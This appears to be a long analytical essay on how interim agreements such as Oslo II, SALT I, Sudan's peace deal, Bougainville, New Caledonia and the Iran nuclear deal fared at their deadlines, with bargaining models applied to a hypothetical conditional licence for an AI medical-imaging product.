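Explanations of Oslo's outcome often conflate why the parties never reached a final settlement with why the interim rules survived without one. Rabin's assassination is relevant mainly to the first question. A Jewish extremist killed him in November 1995, five weeks after the signing of Oslo II, and Netanyahu won the election that followed. Chatham House's *What Can We Learn From Previous Efforts?* (2018) observes that Netanyahu did not share Rabin's commitment to the process and that even small steps under him required American intervention.

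This largely explains why the permanent status talks had barely begun by May 1999. It explains less about July 2000, when an Israeli government that wanted an agreement negotiated on the core issues but failed to get one. Rabin might have failed too. Chatham House finds it unclear whether he and Arafat were committed to meeting each other's minimum terms, and Ben-Ami recalls that a series of suicide bombings had weakened Rabin politically before his death.

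Opponents on both sides damaged the process through violence. But the second intifada began after the five years had ended and Camp David had failed, so it cannot have caused the missed deadline or the failure of the talks. It helps explain why the interim rules lasted after 2000, when both publics had less reason to trust a settlement and the Israeli army had returned to Area A. The earlier attacks better explain the missed deadline, and the design of the accords may have made them more damaging. Chatham House argues that the step-by-step approach gave Israeli politicians who opposed the process time to organise and win the next election. If so, the length of the interim period contributed to the missed deadline.

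Each side also failed to do what the other expected. Israel fell behind on redeployments and kept building settlements. In Chatham House's account, the Palestinians did not suppress armed groups as firmly as they could have, and Arafat seemed to see violence as a possible source of pressure. Whether settlement building broke the agreement depends on how one reads the standstill clause. Ben-Ami criticises the accords and Singer defends them, but both write that Oslo placed no specific limit on settlements. It is also hard to separate poor performance from the drafting as a cause, because the parties had set no penalty for it and had given no outsider the power to decide who was at fault.

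Ben-Ami puts more weight on the "constructive ambiguity" of the accords, which let each side expect a different outcome. By the time the leaders discussed a final settlement, he argues, no Israeli offer could satisfy what he calls the Palestinians' unrealistic expectations. He was on the Israeli side of the 2000 talks, and Palestinian negotiators would describe the offers differently. Whoever was right about Camp David, the drafters made Oslo easier to sign by leaving out the terms of the final settlement, so the parties did not find out how far apart they were until the interim period was over.

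Chatham House also faults the Clinton administration for not involving itself more actively during Netanyahu's first term. But American involvement peaked at Camp David, which still failed, although a better-prepared summit might have gone differently. Outsiders also had influence in April 1999, when they helped persuade Arafat to drop the one move that could have made the deadline matter. Foreign governments have since helped to pay for the PA, and outside involvement has done more to keep the interim regime going than to replace it.

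A former legal adviser to Israel's Foreign Ministry, writing in The Jerusalem Post in June 2026, sees the limited role of outsiders as a strength of Oslo's design. He argues that only direct negotiation could create the trust a lasting peace needs, and that foreign recognition of a Palestinian state undermines the agreement by prejudging issues the parties had reserved for themselves. But a design that relies only on direct negotiation has no fallback when negotiation stops.

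### Why the interim rules outlasted the talks

The open-ended wording of Oslo II explains only part of what happened after 4 May 1999. Events followed the text on land, where Israel kept whatever it had not transferred, but nobody enforced the firm limit on the Council's term. Large changes on the ground also continued despite the standstill clause, which on its broader reading was meant to prevent them.

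Unequal power explains this pattern better. Israel could build in Area C, send its army into Area A or withhold customs revenue without Palestinian consent, but the Palestinians could not gain land or collect the revenue without Israel's. Provisions generally lasted when Israel could accept them and weakened when they constrained it. The survival of the Council and the PA fits this explanation. Chatham House describes an "outsourcing of the occupation" in which the PA takes responsibility for Israel's security as well as its own, with relatively little political harm to Israeli leaders.

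Israel's greater power doesn't explain how it chose to use that power, though. Israel was also the stronger party in 1994 and 1995, when it handed over Gaza's towns and then most West Bank cities. In 2005 it evacuated its 21 settlements in Gaza and four more in the northern West Bank. That withdrawal shows that a government can reverse an arrangement even when people have come to rely on it heavily, if it is willing to accept the political consequences, although far fewer settlers lived in Gaza then than live in the West Bank now.

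The default rule and the imbalance of power reinforced each other. Because the interim rules continued when nobody acted, the side that wanted change had to obtain it, and that side had less power to do so. The United Nations' *Settlement Will Not Be Reached* records Al-Kidwa's warning before the deadline that doing nothing would amount to surrendering Palestinian rights to Israeli will. His alternative was unilateral action, but the threat of annexation made that look worse than waiting.

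If the balance of power between Israel and the Palestinians had been reversed, the same wording might have produced a different result. A regulator that can withdraw an expired licence at any time is in a stronger position than the Palestinians were, even if the licence contains no default rule. Its position becomes more like theirs if the developer controls all the evidence, or if hospitals can no longer work without the product.

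### The case for keeping the interim regime

Singer has defended the outcome as well as the text. In The Cairo Review's *Developing the Concept of Palestinian Autonomy*, he adapts Churchill's remark about democracy to argue that, until the time is ripe for a permanent settlement, autonomy is the worst form of government except for all the others. He is comparing autonomy with a return to direct military rule, not with a peace treaty, which nobody had managed to negotiate.

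This view has considerable merit. In a few years Israel and the PLO moved from hostility to mutual recognition, security cooperation and regular dialogue, as Chatham House acknowledges in an otherwise critical account. The Palestinians gained an elected legislature and control of most civil affairs in their cities. If the accords had lapsed on 4 May 1999, all of that would have been at risk, and there is no reason to think a settlement would have followed.

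However, the history Singer recounts also weakens his defence. The idea of Palestinian autonomy came from Menachem Begin, then Israel's prime minister, who proposed it in 1977 as a permanent arrangement that would keep the West Bank and Gaza under Israeli control. Begin's plan mentioned a review after five years but did not specify how it would work or involve anyone besides Israel. Singer, then a young military lawyer, advised against making autonomy permanent. He thought the Palestinians and neighbouring Arab states would accept it only if it was very broad, or limited in time so that it seemed to lead towards a state. In the Camp David Accords of 1978, Israel and Egypt turned autonomy into a five-year transition, and the Oslo negotiators adopted that model.

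The time limit was therefore part of what made autonomy acceptable. According to Singer, Rabin and his foreign minister, Shimon Peres, meant autonomy to lead to a separate Palestinian entity. But without a working end date, the arrangement has come to resemble the permanent autonomy that Begin wanted. An interim regime can be better than none and still be a bad bargain for a party that accepted it because it was supposed to end.

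### What another clause might have changed

Oslo II shows one way an interim arrangement can outlast its deadline. The deadline passed with no rule for what came next, the stronger party could tolerate the existing arrangement, and replacing it kept getting harder. The record is detailed enough to follow this from the Central Council's vote to the settler figures for 2023. But one case cannot show how often time limits end this way. Nor can it show what different wording would have achieved, because the same imbalance of power shaped both the negotiated wording and what followed.

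If Oslo II had been set to expire on 4 May 1999 unless both sides renewed it, the Palestinians would have had more to lose than Israel, and Israel could have demanded concessions for agreeing to renew. A clause automatically transferring the rest of Area C to the Palestinians, apart from settlements and military sites, would have put the pressure on Israel instead. But Israel would have had to sign it, and in 1995 Rabin's government was willing to promise only redeployments whose size, according to Singer, Israel would decide itself.

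## Other interim settlements and fixed-term treaties that reached their dates

Oslo II had no rule for what would happen after its five-year limit, but other agreements did, and their rules varied. A 1972 American-Soviet limit on missiles was to expire after five years. Peace agreements in Sudan, Papua New Guinea and New Caledonia provided for votes on independence that differed in legal effect. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a single complaint could bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

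### A missile freeze that expired on time

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union ended the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with a permanent treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive weapons. The interim agreement froze the number of long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022) explains. The two countries put off the harder task of agreeing full limits on offensive weapons.

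Under the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement would "remain in force for a period of five years unless replaced earlier" by a fuller one. The parties also promised to continue active negotiations, and they included a no-prejudice clause much like the one in Oslo II. During the talks, the American negotiator warned that if five years passed without a fuller agreement, the United States might have grounds to leave the treaty on missile defences.

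Neither the promise nor the threat led to a replacement in time. In November 1974 the two leaders informally agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers, but the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* describes the talks as stalemated for another five years. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter tried to replace those terms with deeper cuts, but this attempt also failed.

The interim agreement expired on 3 October 1977. In late September, each government had announced that it would keep to the limits while the talks continued, provided the other did the same. The United States did not carry out its threat. The two sides signed a second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, but the US Senate never approved it. Both countries still largely observed its limits until November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded them, eleven months after the treaty would have expired.

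The limits stayed in place after their legal term ended because both governments decided to continue them and said so publicly, so this was not hardening. With a plain expiry clause, nobody can argue that the old rule still binds, which avoids the difficulty that kept Israel and the PLO from agreeing on an extension in 1999.

Two other conditions made the extension easy. Each superpower could resume building if the other did, so neither depended on the other's goodwill. The freeze also constrained them little, because it capped missiles but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries went on adding warheads. *SALT Treaties* concludes that the agreement placed only modest limits on strategic missiles. Governments may be less willing to prolong a rule that constrains them more.

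### Sudan's binding referendum

Sudan's Comprehensive Peace Agreement of January 2005 ended more than twenty years of war between the government in Khartoum and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement, which fought for the south. The agreement set a six-year interim period, from July 2005 to July 2011. Six months before it ended, southerners would vote on whether to stay in Sudan or secede, and the result would take effect without approval from the national parliament.

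Preparations ran late. The parties had also promised national elections by July 2009 but held them in April 2010, and the referendum commission started work only that summer. Polling still opened on 9 January 2011, as planned. Almost 99 percent of voters chose secession, and South Sudan became independent on 9 July, when the interim period ended.

The binding clause mattered largely because Khartoum could not safely ignore it. The agreement let the south keep its own army and government during the interim period, so cancelling the vote would have risked another war against an organised opponent. The United States and neighbouring governments also pressed both sides to keep to the date. The Palestinians had no comparable leverage in 1999.

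The same parties scheduled a second referendum for the same day, but it never took place. Residents of Abyei, a disputed border district with oil, were to choose between north and south, but the parties disagreed over whether the Misseriya, herders who bring their cattle through the district each year, counted as residents. The answer would probably have decided the result, so each side had reason to block a vote on the other's terms, and setting a firm date did not resolve the dispute.

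Sudan also shows the danger of judging an arrangement by whether it meets its deadline. Fighting broke out in South Kordofan, on the northern side of the new border, a month before independence. The two states fought over an oilfield in 2012. A civil war that began in South Sudan in December 2013 caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. The country's leaders extended their transitional government in 2022 and 2024 instead of holding elections. In April 2023 another war began in the north, between the Sudanese army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces.

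The referendum did not cause all of this, and cancelling it might have restarted the older war. But the parties had spent six years preparing for the vote and left the border, the oil and the future of the armed groups on both sides largely unsettled.

### Bougainville's referendum and the vote that followed

In the late 1980s, war broke out between Bougainville, a group of islands in eastern Papua New Guinea, and the national government. It killed about 15,000 people, according to eNCA's *PNG rejects independence for Bougainville region* (2026). The 2001 peace agreement gave the islands an autonomous government and deferred the question of independence. The version published in the National Gazette (2001) set a referendum for between ten and fifteen years after the election of the first autonomous government and made the outcome "subject to ratification (final decision-making authority)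 of the National Parliament".

Bougainville got a referendum only by accepting that the result would need ratification. A supplement on the agreement from the Autonomous Bougainville Government (2018) recounts that the national government did not want a binding result, while some Bougainvilleans wanted a binding vote within three to five years. Brucker (2026), in *A Turbulent Week for Bougainville*, writes that Australian mediators assured the national delegation that ratification would prevent secession, while Bougainville's negotiators came to believe that a clear result would bring international support. Each side could sign because it expected the ratification clause to work in its favour, much as Ben-Ami says the two sides did with Oslo's ambiguities.

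Bougainville's first autonomous government took office in 2005, so the window for the referendum closed in 2020. In late 2019, 97.7 percent of voters chose independence. The agreement set no date for the steps after the vote. Under the constitution, the two governments had to consult each other before parliament considered the result, and this took seven years. The Lowy Institute's *Bougainville independence* describes talks that often stalled on technical issues, mostly about parliament's role in ratification. The delay did not hurt the national government, which wanted to keep the islands.

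Parliament rejected the result by 81 votes to 25 on 2 December 2026. Under rules set by the national government, ratification needed three quarters of the 118 members, or 89 votes, according to eNCA. Independence would have fallen far short of a simple majority too. The Lowy Institute puts support at 30 percent of the votes cast, but 25 out of 106 is just under 24 percent.

The two governments had negotiated a plan for a phased transfer of powers leading to independence. The plan would have applied only if parliament endorsed the referendum, and Brucker notes that it made no provision for a rejection. The existing autonomy therefore continues. Prime Minister James Marape has proposed fifteen more years of expanding self-government, after which, in the Lowy Institute's words, the question "could" return to parliament. Under that wording, parliament could let the second period end without a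 vote.

It is too early to know how Bougainville will respond. In 2025 both governments promised that, whatever parliament decided, they would accept it and return to talks, and the Lowy Institute sees the orderly debate as a sign that the agreement's institutions are still working. But Bougainville's president, Ishmael Toroama, a former rebel commander, plans a declaration of self-government in September 2027 and independence by the end of the decade, according to eNCA. The day after the vote, PINA's *President Toroama vows to pursue Bougainvillle independence after PNG Parliament vote* (2026) reported that he would keep pursuing independence.

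The peace has lasted 25 years, which is a strong argument for the compromise. A binding clause might have settled the islands' status in 2019, but the national government refused to sign one.

### New Caledonia after three votes

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, has reached the end of a fixed term twice. After violence between supporters and opponents of independence in the 1980s, the Matignon accords of 1988 set a ten-year period of peace and development, with a vote on self-determination in 1998. As that vote approached, the parties chose to negotiate instead, according to Gosselin's parliamentary report (2026), *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à la Nouvelle-Calédonie*. Both sides apparently preferred a compromise to a referendum that one of them would lose. They signed the Nouméa Accord in May 1998, and 71 percent of voters approved it that November.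 This is the clearest success for a deadline among these cases, although the scheduled vote never took place.

The Nouméa Accord provided for a twenty-year transition and between one and three referendums on full sovereignty. If voters said no, a third of the members of the territory's Congress could call another vote. After a third refusal, according to the text quoted in *Réflexion sur la sortie de l’Accord de Nouméa* (2021), the political partners would meet "to examine the situation thus created". Until a new political organisation emerged, the existing one would stay in force at its latest stage, without reverting to an earlier one. France wrote this continuation rule, which Oslo II lacked, into its constitution.

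| Referendum | Votes against independence | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2018 | 56.7% | 81% |
| 4 October 2020 | 53.3% | 85.7% |
| 12 December 2021 | about 96% | 43.9% |

The third result differs so much from the others because the main independence parties boycotted the vote. Many Kanak, the territory's indigenous people, were mourning relatives who had died of Covid-19, and the parties had asked for a postponement. The French government could legally have waited until October 2022 but kept the December date. The series of votes finished on schedule, but the losing side did not accept the result.

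After that, the partners had only a duty to meet, with no deadline for reaching agreement. Talks resumed in 2023. Meanwhile, the old institutions and the restricted electoral roll for provincial elections stayed in place. A 2007 constitutional amendment had limited that roll, broadly, to people settled in the territory before November 1998 and their children, in order to protect the political balance until the referendums. Gosselin calculates that the share of registered voters excluded from provincial elections rose from 7.9 percent in 1998 to 17.4 percent, or 38,318 people, in 2025. A rule that was tolerable for a few years became harder to defend as the population changed. A temporary AI rule that applies above a fixed amount of computing power could also become harder to defend as that amount becomes cheaper.

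In January 2024 the French government introduced a bill that would have added about 25,800 voters to the roll. Riots began on 13 May, while parliament was considering the bill. Gosselin reports an official toll of fourteen deaths and estimated damage of about €2.5 billion. President Emmanuel Macron suspended the reform in June.

Negotiators then tried to replace the accord. In July 2025 they signed a text at Bougival, near Paris, that would have created a State of New Caledonia within the French Republic. The FLNKS, the main pro-independence coalition, withdrew its support soon afterwards. The remaining parties signed a supplement in January 2026, and the French Senate approved the constitutional bill in February. The National Assembly rejected it without debate on 2 April, by 190 votes to 107, as Devpolicy's *After Bougival* (2026) recounts. The bill could still return to the Senate, but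 by late August one pro-independence party that had signed both texts considered the process over. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *L'UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026) reports that the party still wanted to keep parts of Bougival for future talks.

The provincial elections were due in May 2024, but French legislators postponed them three times, by 25 months in all. France's constitutional court, the Constitutional Council, reviewed the third postponement and held that the elections could not be delayed beyond 28 June 2026. They took place that day, according to Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). The Council could refuse another extension, a power no court or arbitrator had over the Palestinian Council's mandate.

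New Caledonia is also harder than Oslo to explain by differences in power. The continuation rule there favours the independence movement, which has lost three referendums and holds few seats in the French parliament. In April 2026 the FLNKS asked for elections on the existing restricted roll, according to Devpolicy, while its opponents wanted to widen it. The French government had far more power but could not change the rule, because it needed a constitutional amendment and lacked the votes. A default that is hard to change can therefore help a weaker party, but it can also leave both sides with arrangements that neither regards as a settlement.

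### How Iran's sanctions came back

The nuclear deal of July 2015 between Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which was to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. If nothing went wrong before then, the Council would end its consideration of the programme.

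The Western powers wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Normally the Council can impose sanctions only with nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. The negotiators solved this by reversing what the Council had to vote on. Their procedure, which people call snapback, had four steps:

1. A state taking part in the deal notified the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance by another.
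2. The Council had thirty days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If no member proposed such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
4. If the Council did not adopt it, the earlier sanctions applied again once the thirty days were over.

A veto normally blocks sanctions, but here France, Britain or the United States could restore them alone by vetoing the continuation of relief, even if all fourteen other Security Council members objected.

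The United States tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020. It had left the deal in 2018, but argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most Council members rejected this argument, and the Council's president declined to put a new resolution to a vote. The United States declared the sanctions restored the next month, but most governments ignored the declaration. Even with an automatic procedure, someone had to decide whether a valid complaint had started it.

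France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits on enriched uranium since 2019, the year after the American withdrawal, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three European governments offered to postpone snapback for up to six months if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides could not agree. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes, and the sanctions came back into force on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

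Iran, Russia and China maintain that this was invalid. They argue that the Europeans had broken the deal by failing to provide the promised relief, and had not completed its dispute procedure before going to the Council. The Europeans reply that they began that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran never returned to compliance. The European case is stronger than the American one in 2020, because the Europeans had not left the deal and the resolution required only that the complaining state "believes" there has been significant non-performance. But the deal treats a complaint to the Council as the last stage of the dispute procedure, so the objection about the missing steps has some basis, though no court has ruled on it.

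The European Union restored its own sanctions, while Russia and China refused to recognise the UN ones. Snapback had the legal effect its drafters intended, but states disagreed about whether it was lawful. It also did not restore the nuclear limits Iran had abandoned.

The three governments had complained of Iranian breaches for more than five years, but they used snapback only weeks before their power to do so would have expired on 18 October. The end date forced them to decide. A regulator could write a rule like snapback into the X-ray licence, so that a hospital's formal complaint about missed tumours would suspend the licence after thirty days unless the regulator voted to keep it. That would protect patients if the regulator were slow to act, but a competitor could also threaten the licence by getting a friendly hospital to complain.

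### Dated events and dated talks

| Case | Term | Question deferred | Default in the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Five years, to October 1977 | Full limits on offensive nuclear weapons | Expiry | It expired; both sides chose to keep observing it |
| Sudan | Six years, to July 2011 | Unity or secession of the south | Binding referendum | Vote on time, then secession; later wars in both states |
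| Bougainville | Referendum within 10–15 years of first autonomous government | Independence | Referendum, then ratification with no date | Vote within the window; parliament rejected the result seven years later |
| New Caledonia | About twenty years from 1998 | Full sovereignty | Up to three referendums, then talks while existing rules continue | Three votes against; no agreed replacement by 2026 |
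| Iran nuclear deal | Ten years, to October 2025 | Normal status for Iran's nuclear programme | Sanctions end, unless a complaint restores them first | Sanctions restored in September 2025; validity disputed |

Scheduled events happened on time more often than negotiators met their deadlines. South Sudan and Bougainville voted when their agreements required, and New Caledonia held all three of its referendums. The SALT freeze ended legally on its set date, and snapback took thirty days. Negotiators rarely agreed on a replacement by the date they had set. SALT II came almost two years late, the talks over Bougainville's result lasted seven years, and New Caledonia still has no successor to the Nouméa Accord. The exception is the Matignon accords, which negotiators replaced in time as a vote that both sides wanted to avoid approached. Oslo's missed deadline for a settlement fits the general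 pattern.

Scheduled events were less likely to happen when the parties had left part of the procedure for later agreement, as in Abyei. Even a vote held on time did not settle the dispute unless the text gave the result legal effect. Bougainville's referendum produced a clearer result than many that have created states, but it left the decision to a parliament that opposed independence. Setting a date for a safety evaluation in a conditional licence would probably get the evaluation done, but the licence would also have to specify what happens to the product if the system fails the evaluation or the evaluators never report.

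### What a random sample of treaties adds

Famous cases cannot show how common time limits are. Koremenos, the political scientist whose model of treaty duration links time limits to uncertainty, assembled a random sample of 234 international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that the typical agreement has a finite duration. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements set an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones. Time limits are therefore ordinary in treaties, and including one does not suggest that the parties lacked commitment.

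Her earlier *Contracting around International Uncertainty* also linked finite terms to risk aversion and found that states use them less when they are burdensome. Many fixed-term agreements lead to another agreement or a series of them. A treaty that disappears from an official list may therefore have ended as planned or been replaced, so counting disappearances as failures would be misleading.

States have other ways to limit a commitment. Most treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice, and a minority contain an escape clause, which lets a member suspend some of its obligations in stated circumstances and resume them later. An escape clause suits a temporary shock, such as a financial crisis, whereas the end of a finite term reopens the whole bargain. Snapback differed from both because it let one side withdraw the benefits the other had received.

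Finite terms may also speed up the first agreement. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found, in a random sample, that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. However, states may choose finite terms for matters that were easier to settle anyway.

These figures mostly describe what states write into treaties. They do not show how often a fixed term ended in a considered decision, rather than becoming permanent by default or lapsing without review. The exit terms proposed for AI treaties have no outcomes to count yet.

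### Why the default is not the whole cause

Binding default rules could look effective partly because negotiators obtain them only where they are likely to work. A government that expects to lose a binding referendum will usually refuse to promise one, as Papua New Guinea's did. A government that does accept one may already face other pressure to comply, such as the southern army in Sudan. The well-known cases are also unrepresentative, because an interim agreement that ended quietly on its date attracts less attention than one that led to a war or a new state.

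Comparing provisions within a single agreement removes some of these differences, since the parties are the same. In Sudan, the southern referendum took place but the one in Abyei did not. In Bougainville, the vote with a set date came on time, while the decision without one took seven years. But the parties may have left a step vague or undated because they found it the hardest to agree on.

New Caledonia's provincial elections are a closer comparison, because the election and the parties stayed the same while the limit on delay changed. Legislators postponed the vote three times when they were free to do so. After the Constitutional Council ruled out more delay, the vote took place on the last permitted day. The ruling may not fully explain the timing, because the collapse of the Bougival bill in April had also removed the main reason for waiting.

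Regulators have an advantage over peace negotiators because they can usually set the default in a conditional licence without the developer's consent, so they do not have to weaken it to get a signature. They may still face lobbying when they draft the rule and again as the date approaches.

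## Bargaining theory and experiments on deadlines

In a bargaining model, unlike in a real peace negotiation, a theorist can change the default rule and keep everything else the same. Experimenters can do this with real people, who usually bargain over small sums for a few minutes.

### What each side gets without a deal

Economists use the term *disagreement point* for what each side gets if they make no deal. When an interim arrangement reaches its deadline, the default rule largely determines the disagreement point. If the X-ray licence continues by default, the developer keeps its sales and the regulator goes without the missing evidence. If it ends, the developer loses its sales and patients lose the product.

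A party that cares only about its own payoff will accept a proposal only if the proposal is worth at least as much to it as disagreement. It therefore has a reason to stall if it does better under the default than under any deal the other side would offer. It can stall without openly rejecting anything, by asking for another study or disputing the agenda until the deadline passes.

The default also affects the terms of a deal, because people will accept a worse offer when the fallback is worse. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and can make voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they reject it, spending falls to a level fixed by law. Suppose the decisive voter would ideally spend $100 million and dislikes overspending and underspending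 equally. If rejection leaves the schools with $80 million, the official can get at most $120 million. If it leaves them with nothing, the official can get up to $200 million.

Oregon school budgets later provided a real-world test. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its levy often fell back to very low spending or none at all. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is better evidence than a comparison of peace agreements because the fallback changed for existing districts, although other conditions in Oregon may have changed too.

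Romer and Rosenthal also drew a more speculative conclusion about sunset legislation. Congress was then considering a bill to review federal programmes from a zero base every five years, and they warned that the bill could strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline. If legislators could not tolerate the end of a programme, and the agency wrote the renewal proposal, the prospect of a zero budget would help the agency get more money.

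An expiring AI licence carries the same risk. Expiry puts pressure on the developer if the regulator drafts the final rules, but on the regulator if the developer drafts the renewal terms and hospitals cannot do without its X-ray system.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, full certainty and no vote trading. The single-vote assumption matters a great deal. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled a setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each one to the outcome of earlier votes. In their model the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, even though the voters see what she is doing. The result requires, roughly, that she can always find a change that she and some majority both prefer, which is easier when there are several issues or a budget to divide. A default therefore protects the other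 side less if whoever controls the agenda can keep making new proposals.

### A developer's choice at the deadline

Suppose the X-ray developer gains 6 a year under its interim licence, 5 a year under the proposed final rules, which require more testing, and 0 without a licence. The regulator needs the developer to agree to the final rules, perhaps because they won't work without the developer's data.

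If the interim licence continues by default, the developer refuses the final rules, because the licence is worth 6 to it and the rules are worth 5. The regulator could soften the rules until they were worth 6 to the developer, but that might mean giving up the tests the rules were meant to require. If the licence ends by default, the developer accepts the rules, because 5 is more than the 0 it would get without a licence.

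Many real cases fall between these two. The text says that the licence ends, but the developer thinks the regulator may extend it. Call the probability of an extension $p$. By refusing the final rules, the developer can expect

$$6p + 0(1-p) = 6p$$

and it refuses whenever $6p$ exceeds 5, which means whenever $p$ is above about 83 percent. A sunset clause that regulators extend nine times out of ten would leave the developer with an expected 5.4 for refusing, so it would have much the same effect as no sunset clause.

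The threshold depends on how strict the final rules are. If they were worth only 3 a year to the developer, it would refuse whenever it thought an extension more likely than not. So the stricter the final rules a regulator wants, the more believable the expiry date must be.

### How reliance weakens the threat

A threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the interest of whoever makes it. Suppose the product turns out to be unsafe. Ending the licence would prevent 4 units of harm, but it would also disrupt the hospitals that use the product, causing 1 unit of harm for each year the product has been in operation.

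| Years in operation | Harm avoided by ending | Cost of ending | Cost if growth is capped at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

After year four, ending the licence costs more than it saves, so the threat to end it is no longer credible. A five-year term is therefore too long. The developer can foresee that the regulator will extend the licence, so $p$ is close to 100 percent and the developer refuses the final rules, even though the licence has an expiry date. If the regulator caps the product's growth at half the usual rate, the cost at year five is only 2.5, and the threat stays credible until year eight.

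These numbers are invented, and a real regulator would struggle to estimate either column in advance. It might also end one licence, even if that left it worse off, to show other developers that it will do what it says. But the example shows why a longer interim period can make evidence harder to act on, even though it gives everyone more time to gather it.

### Why parties hold out over lasting rules

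Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, a deal is easier to enforce but can take longer to reach. Enforcement is easier because each state can punish the other for cheating. But states must first agree on which deal to enforce, and if it will last for decades, it is worth holding out for better terms.

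In his model, two states prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give in. Let $g$ be the yearly difference between a state's better deal and its worse one, $c_1$ and $c_2$ the yearly costs that the two states bear without an agreement, and $r$ the rate at which they discount the future. The yearly benefits of a deal add up to 1. If the states do not settle immediately, the expected delay is

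$$\frac{g}{r\,(1 + c_1 + c_2 - g)}$$

With $g = 1$, costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected delay is one year. If the states discount the future at only 5 percent, the expected delay doubles to two years, because the better deal is worth more over its lifetime and a state gains little by conceding sooner.

The formula also implies that interim arrangements can lengthen the delay before a final settlement, since their purpose is to make life without one tolerable. Suppose an interim arrangement reduces each side's cost of disagreement from 5 to 0.5. At the original discount rate of 10 percent, the expected delay rises from one year to ten, because each side suffers less while waiting and so waits longer for the other to give in. This does not make interim arrangements a mistake, since people live better during the delay, but negotiators should expect delay even when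 both sides act in good faith.

Fearon finds that the delay is shorter when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time. This fits the treaty sample, in which short-term agreements took less time to negotiate. It also suggests that a regulator and a developer might agree on three-year rules more quickly than on permanent ones, although they would have to bargain again three years later. Fearon expects some of the longest standoffs over territory and constitutions, where the parties know the terms may bind them indefinitely. The permanent status talks under Oslo dealt with matters of this kind.

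A deadline can shorten the waiting if the parties believe it will hold. Fearon draws his evidence from rounds of world trade talks, where he judges that deadlines declared by the negotiators themselves were "largely useless" for drawing out final offers. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. Congress had set that date, and the administration had not asked for an extension. In the Uruguay Round, the president's authority ran out in December 1990, just after talks on agriculture collapsed. Congress extended it to June 1993, and the negotiators missed that date as well. The law behind the 1990 deadline allowed a two-year extension from the start, which probably made that deadline less convincing.

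Two rounds of trade talks are thin evidence, and Fearon presents his own test as preliminary. His argument also depends heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. When compromises between the two are possible and each side knows exactly what the other wants, most models predict immediate agreement. Long standoffs can reappear when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out can then make a side appear strong. Fearon also lists ordinary reasons for delay, such as technical complexity and the time needed to build support at home.

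### When the interim period shifts power

Bargaining is harder still if the interim period will make one side stronger. That side may promise not to use its new power, but it will have a strong incentive to break the promise once it can. This is a *commitment problem*, and it can prevent a deal that would leave both sides better off.

In Fearon's example from Cold War nuclear talks, the Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors on its territory because it did not trust American assurances that they would not spy. Nikita Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese will take the cheese. The problem can be worse in civil wars, because a faction that gains control of the state may be able to eliminate its rivals, who could then not punish it for breaking the settlement.

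The X-ray licence has a milder version of this problem. Before deciding whether to grant it, the regulator thinks the evidence from five years of use will be worth 1 to the public, but that there is a 30 percent chance the product will prove unsafe. If the developer grows at the normal rate, the regulator knows it will not end the licence in year five, so an unsafe product will do the public the harm of 4. The expected loss is 1.2, which is more than the evidence is worth, so the regulator refuses to grant the licence.

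The developer could promise to grow slowly. If it grew half as fast, the regulator would end an unsafe licence at a loss of 2.5, the expected loss would fall to 0.75, and granting the licence would be worthwhile. But once licensed, the developer gains from signing up as many hospitals as possible, both for the revenue and because each new hospital makes the regulator less likely to end the licence. The regulator therefore has no reason to believe the promise. A binding cap on growth solves this problem, and the developer might even welcome one if the alternative is no licence. But a cap would mean fewer hospitals and less evidence, and if the evidence were worth less than 0.75, the regulator would refuse again.

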